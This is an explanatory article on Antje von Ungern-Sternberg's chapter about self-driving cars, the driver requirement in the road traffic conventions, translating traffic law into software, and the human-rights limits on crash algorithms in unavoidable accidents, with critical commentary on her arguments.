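# Antje von Ungern-Sternberg on self-driving cars, artificial decision-making and tragic choices

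## What is the chapter about, and does it allow a computer to be the driver?

"Autonomous Driving: Regulatory Challenges Raised by Artificial Decision-Making and Tragic Choices" (2017) is a book chapter by Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a German scholar of public and international law. It discusses computer-driven cars and the problems they pose for laws written with human drivers in mind. It appears on pages 251 to 278 of the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo and published on 28 December 2018. The free copy on the website of her institute in Trier is dated 2017, and its latest references are from August of that year, so the chapter describes the law and the technology as they stood then. For the handbook's second edition, published in June 2025, she wrote on automated law enforcement.

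Von Ungern-Sternberg holds the chair of public law, comparative law, law and religion, and public international law at the University of Trier. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she has taught there since March 2017 and directed an institute for law and digitalization since 2019. Earlier, she spent two years as a research assistant at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose case law on human dignity is important to the second half of the chapter.

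Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether the law permits a machine to decide at all or reserves some decisions for people, how a machine can comply with legal rules, and what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a deadly crash. She draws on German, American and public international law, particularly human rights law, and does not cover liability, data protection or technical product standards. On unavoidable crashes, she concludes that legislatures must set the rules and may not let a car choose victims by age, gender or race. That conclusion presupposes that a computer may lawfully drive.

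Von Ungern-Sternberg takes her definition of an artificial agent from computer science, where it means a program or machine that perceives its surroundings and chooses among possible actions to reach a goal. "Decision-making" in this sense does not mean free will. A driverless underground train has little to decide, since it can vary its speed but has to stay on its rails and normally keeps to a timetable. A car has to choose its speed and its place on a vast road network, and react to other road users. At a yellow light, a human driver can brake or go, depending partly on habit, mood and respect for the rules, while the software computes one definite answer from the distance to the junction and the braking distance.

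### Which cars she means

Von Ungern-Sternberg classifies cars using the scale of SAE International, an association of engineers, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warning systems. At level 1 the car handles either the steering or the speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road. From level 3 the system does all the driving and monitors the road, though only in certain conditions such as motorway cruising. At level 3 a human must respond to requests to take over, but a level 4 car can handle the situation even if nobody responds. A level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a human could. She calls cars of levels 3 to 5 "autonomous" or "self-driving" because a computer drives them. The most advanced cars on sale in mid-2017, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot, were at level 2.

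Her description of level 3 contradicts her own table. She writes that a human must constantly supervise a level 3 car, but under the SAE definitions she reprints in the table, the system watches the road and the human responds to its requests. Böning and Canny (2021), in *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the law from the University of Freiburg, agree with the table that the human need not supervise constantly. The table is the better guide, since constant supervision is what defines level 2. Her argument still holds despite the error.

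The chapter's forecasts have held up less well than its legal analysis. Von Ungern-Sternberg wrote that the technology already existed, and reported that Ford, Google, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Uber intended to sell fully autonomous cars and trucks by 2021. That did not happen, and UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that early predictions of widespread automated driving "failed to materialise". Self-driving cars are instead on the road in a growing number of cities, according to CTV News in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In San Francisco, passengers can book a driverless taxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. The delay does little to weaken her legal argument, which only requires that computers drive on public roads somewhere, and she had called the speed of the change unclear. If anything, the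 delay prolongs the period in which machines and human drivers share the road, when she thinks it matters most that machines follow the law.

### Why "driver" means a human

Two treaties require a driver. Article 8(1) of the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires that every vehicle "shall have a driver". Article 8(1) of the Vienna Convention of 1968, which replaces the Geneva Convention among its members, requires the same for every moving vehicle. When von Ungern-Sternberg wrote, nearly 100 states, including the United States, had ratified the Geneva Convention. She counted 65 parties to the Vienna Convention, most of them European. The United Nations' record of that treaty, *Convention on Road Traffic*, now lists 91.

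Following the usual steps of treaty interpretation, von Ungern-Sternberg concludes that a "driver" must be a human being. The Vienna and Geneva Conventions both define a driver as a "person" who drives, which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean a natural person. She allows that this could change if states one day grant legal personality to artificial agents. The neighbouring provisions also support her reading. Under the Vienna Convention, drivers must be physically and mentally fit, must have the knowledge and skill to drive and must minimise other activities, and states must ban them from using a hand-held phone while the vehicle is moving. The Geneva Convention has fewer such duties, though it too requires drivers to behave in a "reasonable and prudent manner". She also points to the treaties' purpose. They pursue road safety by placing duties on someone who controls the car, whereas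 a legislator who wanted safe self-driving cars would set standards for the car and its software.

The driver's other duties are her best evidence, because a rule about fatigue or telephones makes no sense for a computer. The word "person" is weaker evidence than she suggests, since companies are persons in law too, and she does not consider whether the company that operates a car might count as its driver. Duties of bodily fitness make no more sense for a company than for a computer, so her conclusion probably holds for the Vienna Convention. It is less certain for the Geneva Convention, which lists fewer duties.

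Others have disputed this reading altogether. Von Ungern-Sternberg remarks that American scholars are readier than German ones to count an artificial agent as the driver, and cites the American lawyer Bryant Walker Smith's 2014 article *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* as influential. Smith (2020) reviewed the competing interpretations again in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*. The UK government (2021) considered both conventions flexible enough already. The dispute has practical consequences in the United States, which is bound by the Geneva Convention but not the Vienna one. On von Ungern-Sternberg's reading, an American taxi with no human driver is hard to reconcile with the Geneva Convention.

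### Why she thinks an amendment is enough

Von Ungern-Sternberg treats the human driver requirement as an obstacle that states can remove by amending the conventions. Amending the Geneva Convention generally requires the approval of two thirds of the parties. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment can pass if two thirds of the parties stay silent after it is proposed. But an amendment would achieve little if traffic law were too vague for a machine to follow, so she asks whether the law implicitly requires human judgement.

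Some areas of law do reserve decisions for people. German procedural codes assign the weighing of evidence to the court, which means to human judges. German authorities have discretion when they impose a speeding fine, so a public servant has to look at the individual case. Von Ungern-Sternberg finds an unwritten reservation in the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. She argues that programmers cannot turn this proportionality test into abstract rules, because it depends on many factors that nobody can foresee and evaluate in advance. She concludes that a human must operate a weapon system, at least where civilian losses are expected.

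Von Ungern-Sternberg considers traffic law different because most of it sets fairly precise rules for a car's direction, speed, distance and right of way. It also has general duties, such as the German rule that road users owe each other constant care and mutual respect, but lawmakers can spell these out for typical situations such as congestion, an accident ahead, an approaching ambulance, snow or fog. In situations these rules don't cover, the car can drive defensively, stop, or call on a person in the car or at a remote desk.

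Her argument relies heavily on this last step, which makes the contrast with weapons less sharp than it first appears. A weapon also has a cautious default, which is to hold fire. Stopping a car is not always harmless either, as she concedes a few pages later when she worries about self-driving cars bringing traffic to a standstill. A better basis for her distinction is how often the hard judgement comes up, since every attack that endangers civilians requires it and most car journeys do not.

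### What the amendments changed

States have since taken the route she described, at least for the Vienna Convention. One change, which the chapter does not discuss, was already in force when she wrote. Since 23 March 2016, a new Article 8(5bis) has treated automated systems as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Böning and Canny point out, citing von Ungern-Sternberg's German writing on the subject, that the Convention still required a driver after this change.

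Article 34bis went further by providing that the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, if the system complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate. The wording is in *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which looks after these treaties. The article entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, under *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*.

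The amendment is a legal fiction that lets a car do without a driver, so the treaty still does not treat the computer as one. This fits von Ungern-Sternberg's reading better than the British one, since a state that already counted software as a driver would not strictly need the fiction, though it might welcome the certainty. The fiction applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. The governments that explained the proposal, among them France, Sweden and Russia, wrote that no party has to accept automated driving merely because another party allows it. The Geneva Convention did not change. A UN group of experts has meanwhile been working on a separate treaty text for automated vehicles in traffic. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) set out its tasks, and the UN timetable listed a meeting of the group for December 2025.

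### Turning traffic law into code

Allowing a computer to drive leaves open how it will obey the rules. Von Ungern-Sternberg insists that law has primacy over technology, so a self-driving car must obey every rule that applies to it, regardless of what its engineers find feasible. In her view, a machine cannot determine the law for itself, because people make law in human language for human communities, so someone has to translate it into algorithms. Engineers will work out the details within a framework that international and national regulators set, and they can do this in two ways.

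One approach is to deduce precise rules from general duties. Von Ungern-Sternberg's example is the Michigan Vehicle Code, which requires motorists to drive at a "careful and prudent speed" with regard to traffic, road surface and other conditions. Regulators would turn this into maximum and minimum speeds for particular combinations of speed limit, traffic and weather. Administrative agencies and standard-setting bodies have always made rules like this, and the results are clear and predictable. But anticipating every situation is laborious, and the rules are inflexible when something unforeseen happens.

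The other way is to let the car learn from human drivers. Suppose cargo has fallen onto the road and a solid line, which drivers generally may not cross, runs beside the lane. A car that strictly follows the rule stops and holds up the traffic behind it. A human driver carefully crosses the line and drives on, and a car could learn to do the same. It could also learn to line up with the cars around it when they clear a path for an ambulance in the wrong place, instead of keeping to the rule and blocking the way. Von Ungern-Sternberg would even accept some speeding where it lowers the risk of an accident, for example when a car merges onto a motorway.

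She compares this to customary international law, which grows out of what states do, and to case law, which grows out of judgments. But she notes that motorists, unlike states and courts, have no authority to develop the law. Many also speed for no good reason, and a car that simply imitated them would learn to do the same. She therefore sets three conditions for learning. Humans must supervise it, either by training the car on data that marks acceptable and unacceptable driving or by giving feedback on whether what it has learned is lawful. Any departure from a traffic rule must have a legal justification. And each rule the car learns must be identifiable and explainable. One such rule might be that a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle if this endangers no one, because the flow of traffic is itself an aim of traffic law. She would exclude any form of machine learning whose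 results cannot yet be explained.

These conditions remove a fair part of the expected benefit of learning. If someone must be able to state every learned rule, an engineer could write that rule into the software by hand. Learning is then useful for finding exceptions that the drafters had not thought of, but the car still has only a finite list of rules when it meets the next unforeseen situation.

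### Perception, and whether the car must explain itself

Obeying the law also requires knowledge of the facts. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that it is a technical question how reliably a car recognises its surroundings, and a legal question how reliable it must be before it may use public streets. She thinks self-driving cars will arguably have to surpass human abilities, but leaves open whether they must be close to 100 percent reliable, given that people misjudge things too.

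Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that good results are not enough, because a legal system has to understand how the software works before it can rely on it. She cites an experiment in which researchers examined two programs that had learned to recognise pictures of horses. One used the contours in the picture, while the other relied on a tiny copyright sign that happened to appear on the horse pictures in the training set. Both gave the right answers on those pictures, but they would have performed very differently on pictures without the sign. She adds that small changes to images of traffic signs, invisible to people, can mislead a recognition program, and that stickers or a little spray paint on a real sign might do the same. The horse example supports her worry about hidden errors, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes find out what a program relies on even when the program offers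 no explanation.

Since 2017 the industry has moved towards the kind of learning von Ungern-Sternberg distrusted. She already mentioned an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that learned to drive by observing humans. By 2024 Tesla and the British company Wayve were building driving software around large neural networks trained on recorded driving. Nobody can find a rule about solid lines by inspecting such a network. If her condition means that engineers must be able to state the rule behind each learned departure from the law, it probably excludes these systems.

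On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules centre on another kind of proof, the "safety case". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the supporting evidence: virtual, track and road tests, a safety management system at the manufacturer, and monitoring once the cars are in use. UN News reported that the system must at least match a competent human driver, which is a slightly lower bar than von Ungern-Sternberg's. Manufacturers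 must also use the same three kinds of test to show that the system obeys traffic rules.

These accounts do not require an explanation of each learned rule. A safety case can still meet part of her concern, because engineers can put dropped cargo in front of a car a thousand times, record when it crosses the line on the road, and ask a lawyer whether the pattern is defensible. But these tests only show how the car behaves in situations somebody thought to test. Von Ungern-Sternberg wanted cars to learn so that they could handle situations nobody had thought of, and for those situations a record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than a rule that a lawyer can read.

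## Why does she treat crash decisions as a matter for law, and which rules does she forbid?

A self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule can still crash, because people make mistakes and brakes or traffic lights fail. Its software may then determine who dies by how it reacts in the last second. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls the part of the software that controls this reaction a crash algorithm, and she concentrates on "tragic choices", in which every option will probably kill someone. She argues that such crashes are a question of law, because a legislature can settle them before anyone is in danger and because human rights rule out some of the answers. Most authors at the time treated them as a question of ethics.

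### From the railway switch to the crash algorithm

Philosophers know the problem as the trolley case, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway train is heading for five workers, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. German criminal lawyers have their own version, the "switchman case", which Hans Welzel published in 1951. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) describes it in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by Algorithm?"), a German article that reworks part of the chapter. A goods wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station. A railway official diverts the wagon onto a siding, where it kills three workers.

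Welzel argued that the switchman should not be punished because he had an excuse, even though no statute provides for one. His real concern was doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and claimed after the war that they had selected some patients for death to save many others. German lawyers have since accepted that such an excuse can exist, but still dispute whether the switchman could rely on it. The prevailing view seems to be that he could not, because the workers on the siding were in no danger until he acted.

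In both cases, a court judges one person afterwards who had seconds to decide, and it can decline to punish him without approving of what he did. A crash algorithm is a general rule that programmers write long before any accident. Von Ungern-Sternberg's argument centres on this difference. Since somebody has to write the rule in advance anyway, a legislature can debate it and set it. But the rule is also harder to defend, because whoever writes it has time to think and can't plead panic.

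Some philosophers doubt that the trolley cases have much to do with real crashes. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reviews the dispute. The trolley cases assume that everyone knows who will die, whereas a car has to work with risks. They also leave out legal responsibility, which comes up at once after a real crash. Rebecca Davnall argues that a car in working order should brake hard, because that is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law, and help people work out their priorities even if they never occur.

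Von Ungern-Sternberg anticipated part of this criticism by noting that a crash algorithm would calculate with probabilities, such as a 75 percent chance of injuring a pedestrian and a 60 percent chance of killing him. If Davnall is right, legislators will have much less to decide than the chapter suggests. They would still have a choice to make, because a rule to always brake and never swerve also affects who gets hit.

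### Why the choice should not be left to carmakers or owners

Human rights primarily bind states, and bind carmakers only indirectly. Many human rights systems also impose positive obligations, which require states to protect people from harm by private parties. Von Ungern-Sternberg admits that these obligations are vague, but argues that they demand at least some protection when there is a threat of a grave violation that the state could easily prevent. Crash software fits this description fairly well, since a state can prohibit a setting before the car goes on sale. She adds that lawyers would have to establish the obligation separately for each human rights system.

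Her other reasons are more practical. A parliament is accountable to voters and can balance the interests of passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and insurers. All road users can take a published rule into account. States could also agree on common rules within the road traffic conventions, which would help cars that cross borders.

Above all, she doubts that the market would produce fair rules. Following the researchers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, she argues that no manufacturer or buyer has a reason to choose a fair setting if everyone else keeps a selfish one. Insurers might prefer a car that hits whatever is cheapest to repair, at the expense of people who drive cheap cars. Nyholm recalls a remark that fits von Ungern-Sternberg's worry. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo, a representative of Mercedes, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always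 give priority to their owners.

The incentive argument is the most persuasive of these because it does not depend on a contested reading of human rights. A manufacturer that wanted to be fair would still lose customers to one that did not. But this shows only that a common rule would be useful, so she needs the argument from positive obligations to show that a state must have one.

### Does "death by algorithm" violate human dignity?

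One possible objection is that letting software decide whom to hit violates human dignity, whatever rules it follows. German constitutional lawyers understand human dignity to mean that all people have equal worth and that nobody may treat them as a mere means. German and South African lawyers have argued on this ground against weapons that select their own targets, and von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether the argument extends to cars. Software that works out whom to hit might seem to reduce people to items in a calculation, and a law that permits it might seem to declare some lives worthier than others. Nyholm reports a similar objection from the philosopher John Harris, who does not want machines to condemn people to death. Harris thinks such matters need slow moral and legal deliberation, and von Ungern-Sternberg agrees with him at least on the need for deliberation.

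Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the law already distributes risks of death in advance. Some states make vaccination compulsory, although vaccines very occasionally kill someone. Organ donation rules allocate kidneys and hearts according to medical need, the prospect of success or time on a waiting list. During the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery to choose which young men to draft. She thinks none of this violates dignity as long as the distribution is fair. In her view, a society that wants the benefits of self-driving cars, including far fewer deaths, may accept crash algorithms on the same condition.

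The comparisons are helpful, but each differs from a crash in an important way. A vaccine is not aimed at anyone, whereas the car steers towards a person its sensors have detected. When a patient dies waiting for an organ, the cause of death is the disease rather than the waiting list. The draft selects individuals and exposes them to danger, but the enemy does the killing. In her 2019 article, von Ungern-Sternberg adds another comparison, the power of the police to shoot a hostage-taker as a last resort. This is deliberate killing under a general rule, but she justifies it by the hostage-taker's responsibility for the danger, and a pedestrian on the pavement has no such responsibility.

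So the examples refute the broad objection that any general rule about who bears a deadly risk offends dignity. They do not settle whether the state may have a car steered towards someone who was safe until then. The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on hijacked aircraft is relevant to that question.

### Why the car may not rank people

Von Ungern-Sternberg begins with the principle that a car should first avoid deaths, then injuries, and then property damage. Few would dispute this order, and criminal law and human rights law rank these interests the same way. The order is less clear when probabilities are involved. She asks whether a 50 percent chance of brain damage is worse than a 10 percent chance of death, and whether a car might risk a minor injury to save a unique cultural site. She leaves it to democratic lawmakers to set such thresholds.

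She is much firmer that a car may not choose its victim by race, gender, age or usefulness to society, because every life has equal value. In 2019 von Ungern-Sternberg explained why this includes age, even though the law often takes age into account for other purposes. A voting age is lawful because it concerns maturity, and life insurers may charge older customers more because their risk is higher. Neither is a judgment of a person's worth. An 18-year-old will live with the results of an election for much longer than an 88-year-old, yet each has one vote. Similarly, German courts do not punish the killing of a young person more severely than the killing of an old one.

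Von Ungern-Sternberg goes further and claims that states have a duty to outlaw such settings, even where private companies choose them. The German Ethics Commission also rejected them in 2017, and Germany has since banned them in its road traffic law. The duty is well founded for race, and in Germany for all personal characteristics, but elsewhere it is doubtful for age. She points out that international law protects some of the rights involved as peremptory norms, from which no state may depart, but her examples include racial discrimination and not discrimination by age or gender. She also accepts that fundamental rights in the United States do not create positive obligations of this kind, and that Congress has filled the gap with statutes, though the two she cites concern employment.

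Age is also the characteristic that the public most wants cars to consider. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of a crash and chose what the car should do, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the age, gender, fitness and social status of the possible victims. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also preferred to save women over men and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The visitors were volunteers, so they do not represent the population of any country.

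In 2019, von Ungern-Sternberg misread the organisers of the survey as wanting the preference for children to be followed. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age, though they should be ready to explain themselves and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

The format of the survey's question may also have affected the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, questioned about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose women. A separate group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent wanted equal treatment of children and elderly people. The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had favoured equal treatment, since only the other two options contained the word "kill".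 The team also had data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each factor should count. These visitors most often gave gender no weight, but they still clearly favoured the young. In a driving simulation described in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, about 90 percent of participants saved a child and hit an adult or an elderly person.

A ban on choosing by gender would therefore probably be popular, while a ban on choosing by age might not be. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers popularity irrelevant because human rights limit what a majority may decide, but it matters to a government that has to defend the rule after an accident.

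### Drawing lots

Von Ungern-Sternberg concludes that if the car may not compare two people, a random generator must decide between them, so that everyone has the same risk of death. She adds that a computer would randomize better than people do. The American draft lottery of 1970, for example, reportedly produced skewed results, probably because nobody had mixed the capsules properly.

Her conclusion does not follow from the ban on personal characteristics. A car that always brakes in a straight line also ignores age and gender, without a lottery. In 2019, von Ungern-Sternberg was more cautious, listing the random generator among several methods that the German constitution permits but does not require. That position is easier to defend and leaves the legislature a choice.

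### When age and gender predict who will die

Personal characteristics pose a harder problem because they affect how likely a person is to survive. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes figures from Leonard Evans, who has written on the ethics of traffic deaths. If two drivers are in a crash, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age. She expects that cars will soon be able to recognise age and gender. She mentions this when discussing probabilities and, a page later, prohibits targeting people by age and gender, but she doesn't explain how the two fit together.

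Suppose a car has to hit one of two similar cars, one driven by a 20-year-old and the other by a 70-year-old. If the impact would kill the younger driver in 10 percent of cases, a figure invented for this example, it would kill the older one in 30 percent on Evans's ratio. Tossing a coin would give both the same chance of being hit, but the younger driver would have a 5 percent risk of death and the older one 15 percent. Over 100 such crashes, the coin toss would lead to 20 deaths on average. Always hitting the younger driver would lead to only 10, but that driver would bear the entire risk.

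Von Ungern-Sternberg resolved the contradiction in 2019 by distinguishing between predicting harm and valuing lives. The software may use age and gender to estimate how badly a crash would hurt someone, because it needs accurate estimates to prevent deaths, but it may not treat anyone's death as less important. Ignoring age and gender would harm women and older people. She accepts that using them will make the car hit men and younger people more often, and regards this as justified statistical discrimination.

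The distinction makes sense, since protecting people because they are fragile is not the same as ranking them. But it does not remove the difficulty, because very small differences in risk can decide every case. If a crash would kill a man in 10 percent of cases, by Evans's figure it would kill a woman of his age in 12.8 percent. Software that always chose the lower risk would hit the man every time, and would save between one and two more lives per 100 crashes than a coin toss. Von Ungern-Sternberg saw this problem and proposed "risk corridors", within which the software would treat two risks as equal. She asks whether a difference of 10, 25 or 50 percent should matter but does not answer. In this example, the software would always hit the man under a 25 percent corridor but treat the two risks as equal under a 50 percent one.

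At least among adults, age would still influence the choice under her rule, but in favour of the old. This would surprise many visitors to the Moral Machine website.

Von Ungern-Sternberg also describes a car that must hit one of two cyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car spares the more vulnerable cyclist, it punishes the one who took precautions. If it ignores helmets, or prefers to hit the cyclist without one, it may cause greater harm and disadvantages the unprotected. She uses the example to show that no crash algorithm is free of values. Unlike age, wearing a helmet is a choice, so a rule that spares cyclists without helmets could persuade people to stop wearing them. Separating forecasts of harm from value judgments does not resolve the case. A car that minimized the forecast harm would hit the cyclist with the helmet, but von Ungern-Sternberg also mentions riding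 without one as conduct for which a cyclist might be held responsible.

### May the car protect its passenger first?

In many crashes, one of the two people at risk will be sitting in the self-driving car. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a car on a narrow cliff road that can avoid killing a pedestrian only by driving over the edge. The German lawyer Philipp Weber argued in 2016 that the law must let people choose their own survival and must not force them to ride in a car that would sacrifice them. Criminal law gives his view some support. In an old thought experiment, a shipwrecked sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one. The law may well excuse him, since it does not demand self-sacrifice.

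There is also a practical argument, that people will not buy a car that might kill them. As evidence, she cites *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of Americans conducted between June and November 2015. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, who received 25 cents. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants did not want such a car for themselves. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 if the government did not regulate the software and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the arrival of safer cars.

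Almost none of the participants had ridden in a self-driving car when they gave these answers, and the researchers did not expect the answers to be permanent. The questions also concerned a different rule from hers. Participants judged cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of people, and were not asked about a lottery between one passenger and one pedestrian. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval fell to 23 percent. This suggests that people object to a car that always sacrifices its passenger, but not necessarily to one that gives both people an even chance.

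Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects priority for passengers. She argues that once the state prescribes the rule, passengers no longer choose between selfishness and sacrifice. Like people on a train or a plane, they have handed over both the driving and any decision about a crash. In her view, neither selling more cars nor rewarding people for using a safer technology justifies valuing a passenger's life above a pedestrian's.

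Taken alone, the comparison with a train is close to circular. The passenger has no choice because the state has taken it away, and Weber asked whether the state may do that. The comparison also suits a driverless taxi better than a car that somebody has bought. Her own distinction between a rule and an act gives a stronger answer. The law excuses the sailor because he is about to drown. That excuse doesn't cover a car buyer who chooses in safety, months ahead, at the expense of strangers, so the law is free to prohibit the choice.

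She deals less fully with the warning about delay. If a strict rule kept people in more dangerous cars, more of them would die, and the state has a positive obligation to protect their lives as well. The equal value of lives explains why the passenger gets no privilege in the crash itself, but it does not settle what a legislature should do if denying that privilege leads to more deaths elsewhere.

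Most selfish settings would not involve a death. In 2019 von Ungern-Sternberg wrote that the more practical question is how far a car may favour its passengers' health, or its own bodywork, over other people's health. She found this harder to answer, because the equal value of lives is an absolute rule only when the choice is between one life and another. She expects that, without regulation, manufacturers, insurers and owners would settle the question in their own favour.

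## May a car be programmed to save more people, stay in its lane or count fault?

If a car's software counts injuries and damage as well as deaths, somebody has to decide how much each counts. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which advised the German transport minister, adopted much the same order of life, health and property as von Ungern-Sternberg. It wrote in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that a car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. Von Ungern-Sternberg expects some societies to want exceptions, and imagines software that avoids holy cows on Indian streets.

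The order does not settle her hard case, a choice between a 50 percent chance of a grave injury such as brain damage and a 10 percent chance of death. One way to compare the two is to multiply each probability by the weight of the harm. If death counts as 1 and brain damage as 0.2, both risks come to 0.1. By this method, a legislature should have the car risk the death if it considers brain damage more than a fifth as bad as death, and risk the injury if it considers it less bad than that.

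Lawmakers could avoid deciding how much an injury counts relative to a death by ranking every risk of death above every risk of injury. But the car would then have to impose a 100 percent risk of brain damage on one person to spare another a 1 percent risk of death, which few people would defend. If injuries are weighted instead, they add up. With brain damage counted as 0.2 of a death, six cases outweigh one death, so preventing death no longer always comes first. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich interview about the commission's guidelines, covers only an easy case, in which a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

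### Counting lives

The legal dispute is mostly about deaths. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a car that will hit either one pedestrian or another car with five people in it. Philosophers generally accept killing one person to save five in the trolley case, but they do not accept a surgeon killing a healthy person whose organs would save five patients. She adds her own explanation to theirs: the choice may depend on how many people would be saved only when it is among people already in danger, and a third party may not be sacrificed to save them.

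She concludes that a state may require cars to minimise deaths but need not do so. In her view, such a rule does not violate the right to life, because a state that regulates traffic is protecting life rather than taking it. She also argues that the rule does not violate dignity or equality, because it ranks nobody by personal characteristics and people are in the smaller group by chance. She points out that the number of victims matters in other areas of law too. Courts punish killing five people more severely than killing one, rescue services may go where they can save the most lives, and the law of armed conflict takes account of how many civilians an attack is likely to kill.

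These comparisons give her limited support. Courts count victims when punishing someone for killing them, and a rescue team that goes to the larger group does not injure anyone in the smaller one. Only the law of armed conflict accepts the deaths of bystanders in pursuit of another aim, and few people would want to apply that rule to city traffic.

She stops short of an obligation because human rights law usually lets states choose how to protect life, and because a car will hardly ever face a choice between one death and a hundred. The second reason is a guess about traffic. A full bus can carry dozens of people, and one of her examples a few pages later includes a bus.

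### The hijacked aircraft

The main obstacle in German law is a court decision about terrorism. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared void a provision that allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that attackers were about to use as a weapon. It held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their dignity, because the state would be using their deaths as a means to save others. The Court considered it proportionate to shoot down an aircraft with only attackers on board, since they had created the danger and could end it at any time. But the provision was void even for that case, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.

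Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that a crash algorithm differs from the aircraft case because the state is not actively killing anyone. In 2019, she added that the algorithm distributes the risks of traffic to protect as many lives as possible, and that letting events run their course is also a decision that harms somebody. The TUM interview instead distinguishes the cases on the grounds that the aircraft contains real people whom the authorities can identify, whereas programmers do not know who the victims will be.

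Neither distinction is secure. The aircraft statute was also a general rule, passed before any particular hijacking, so parliament knew no more than a programmer does about who the victims would be. If a law requires carmakers to make a car swerve from five people towards one, the state has a large part in that one death. A pedestrian on the pavement even has a stronger claim to protection than the plane's passengers had, because they would probably have died minutes later when the plane reached its target, while the pedestrian was safe until the car turned.

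A better distinction is how certain the deaths are. Shooting down an airliner almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas people often survive being hit by a braking car. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023) therefore considers the hijacking a misleading model for traffic, where software usually compares chances of avoiding harm. He adds that a car may soon be able to count the people in its path, but probably not to predict which of them would die. His objection is persuasive for most crashes, but less so for the tragic choices central to von Ungern-Sternberg's argument, in which every option will probably kill someone.

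Von Ungern-Sternberg also questions how broadly the judgment applies. She suggests that the judges may have been cautious because officials can rarely be sure what hijackers intend, and she finds a total ban on counting lives unconvincing if one group cannot be saved anyway. That reasoning could apply to passengers on a hijacked aircraft, but not to the pedestrian on the pavement, who would otherwise survive.

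### A divided commission

According to Kirchmair, most German scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf takes a middle position. He considers it unlawful to kill an innocent person, however many others this would save, but thinks there is a duty to keep the number of deaths as low as possible.

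Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm in the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The commission admitted that it had not reached a consensus either, and recommended further study. Rule 9 of its report prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but then says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. The explanation, which Kirchmair quotes at length, is no clearer. It says that minimising the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It rejects sacrificing one person to save several, but suggests that minimisation might be permissible where several lives are already in immediate danger.

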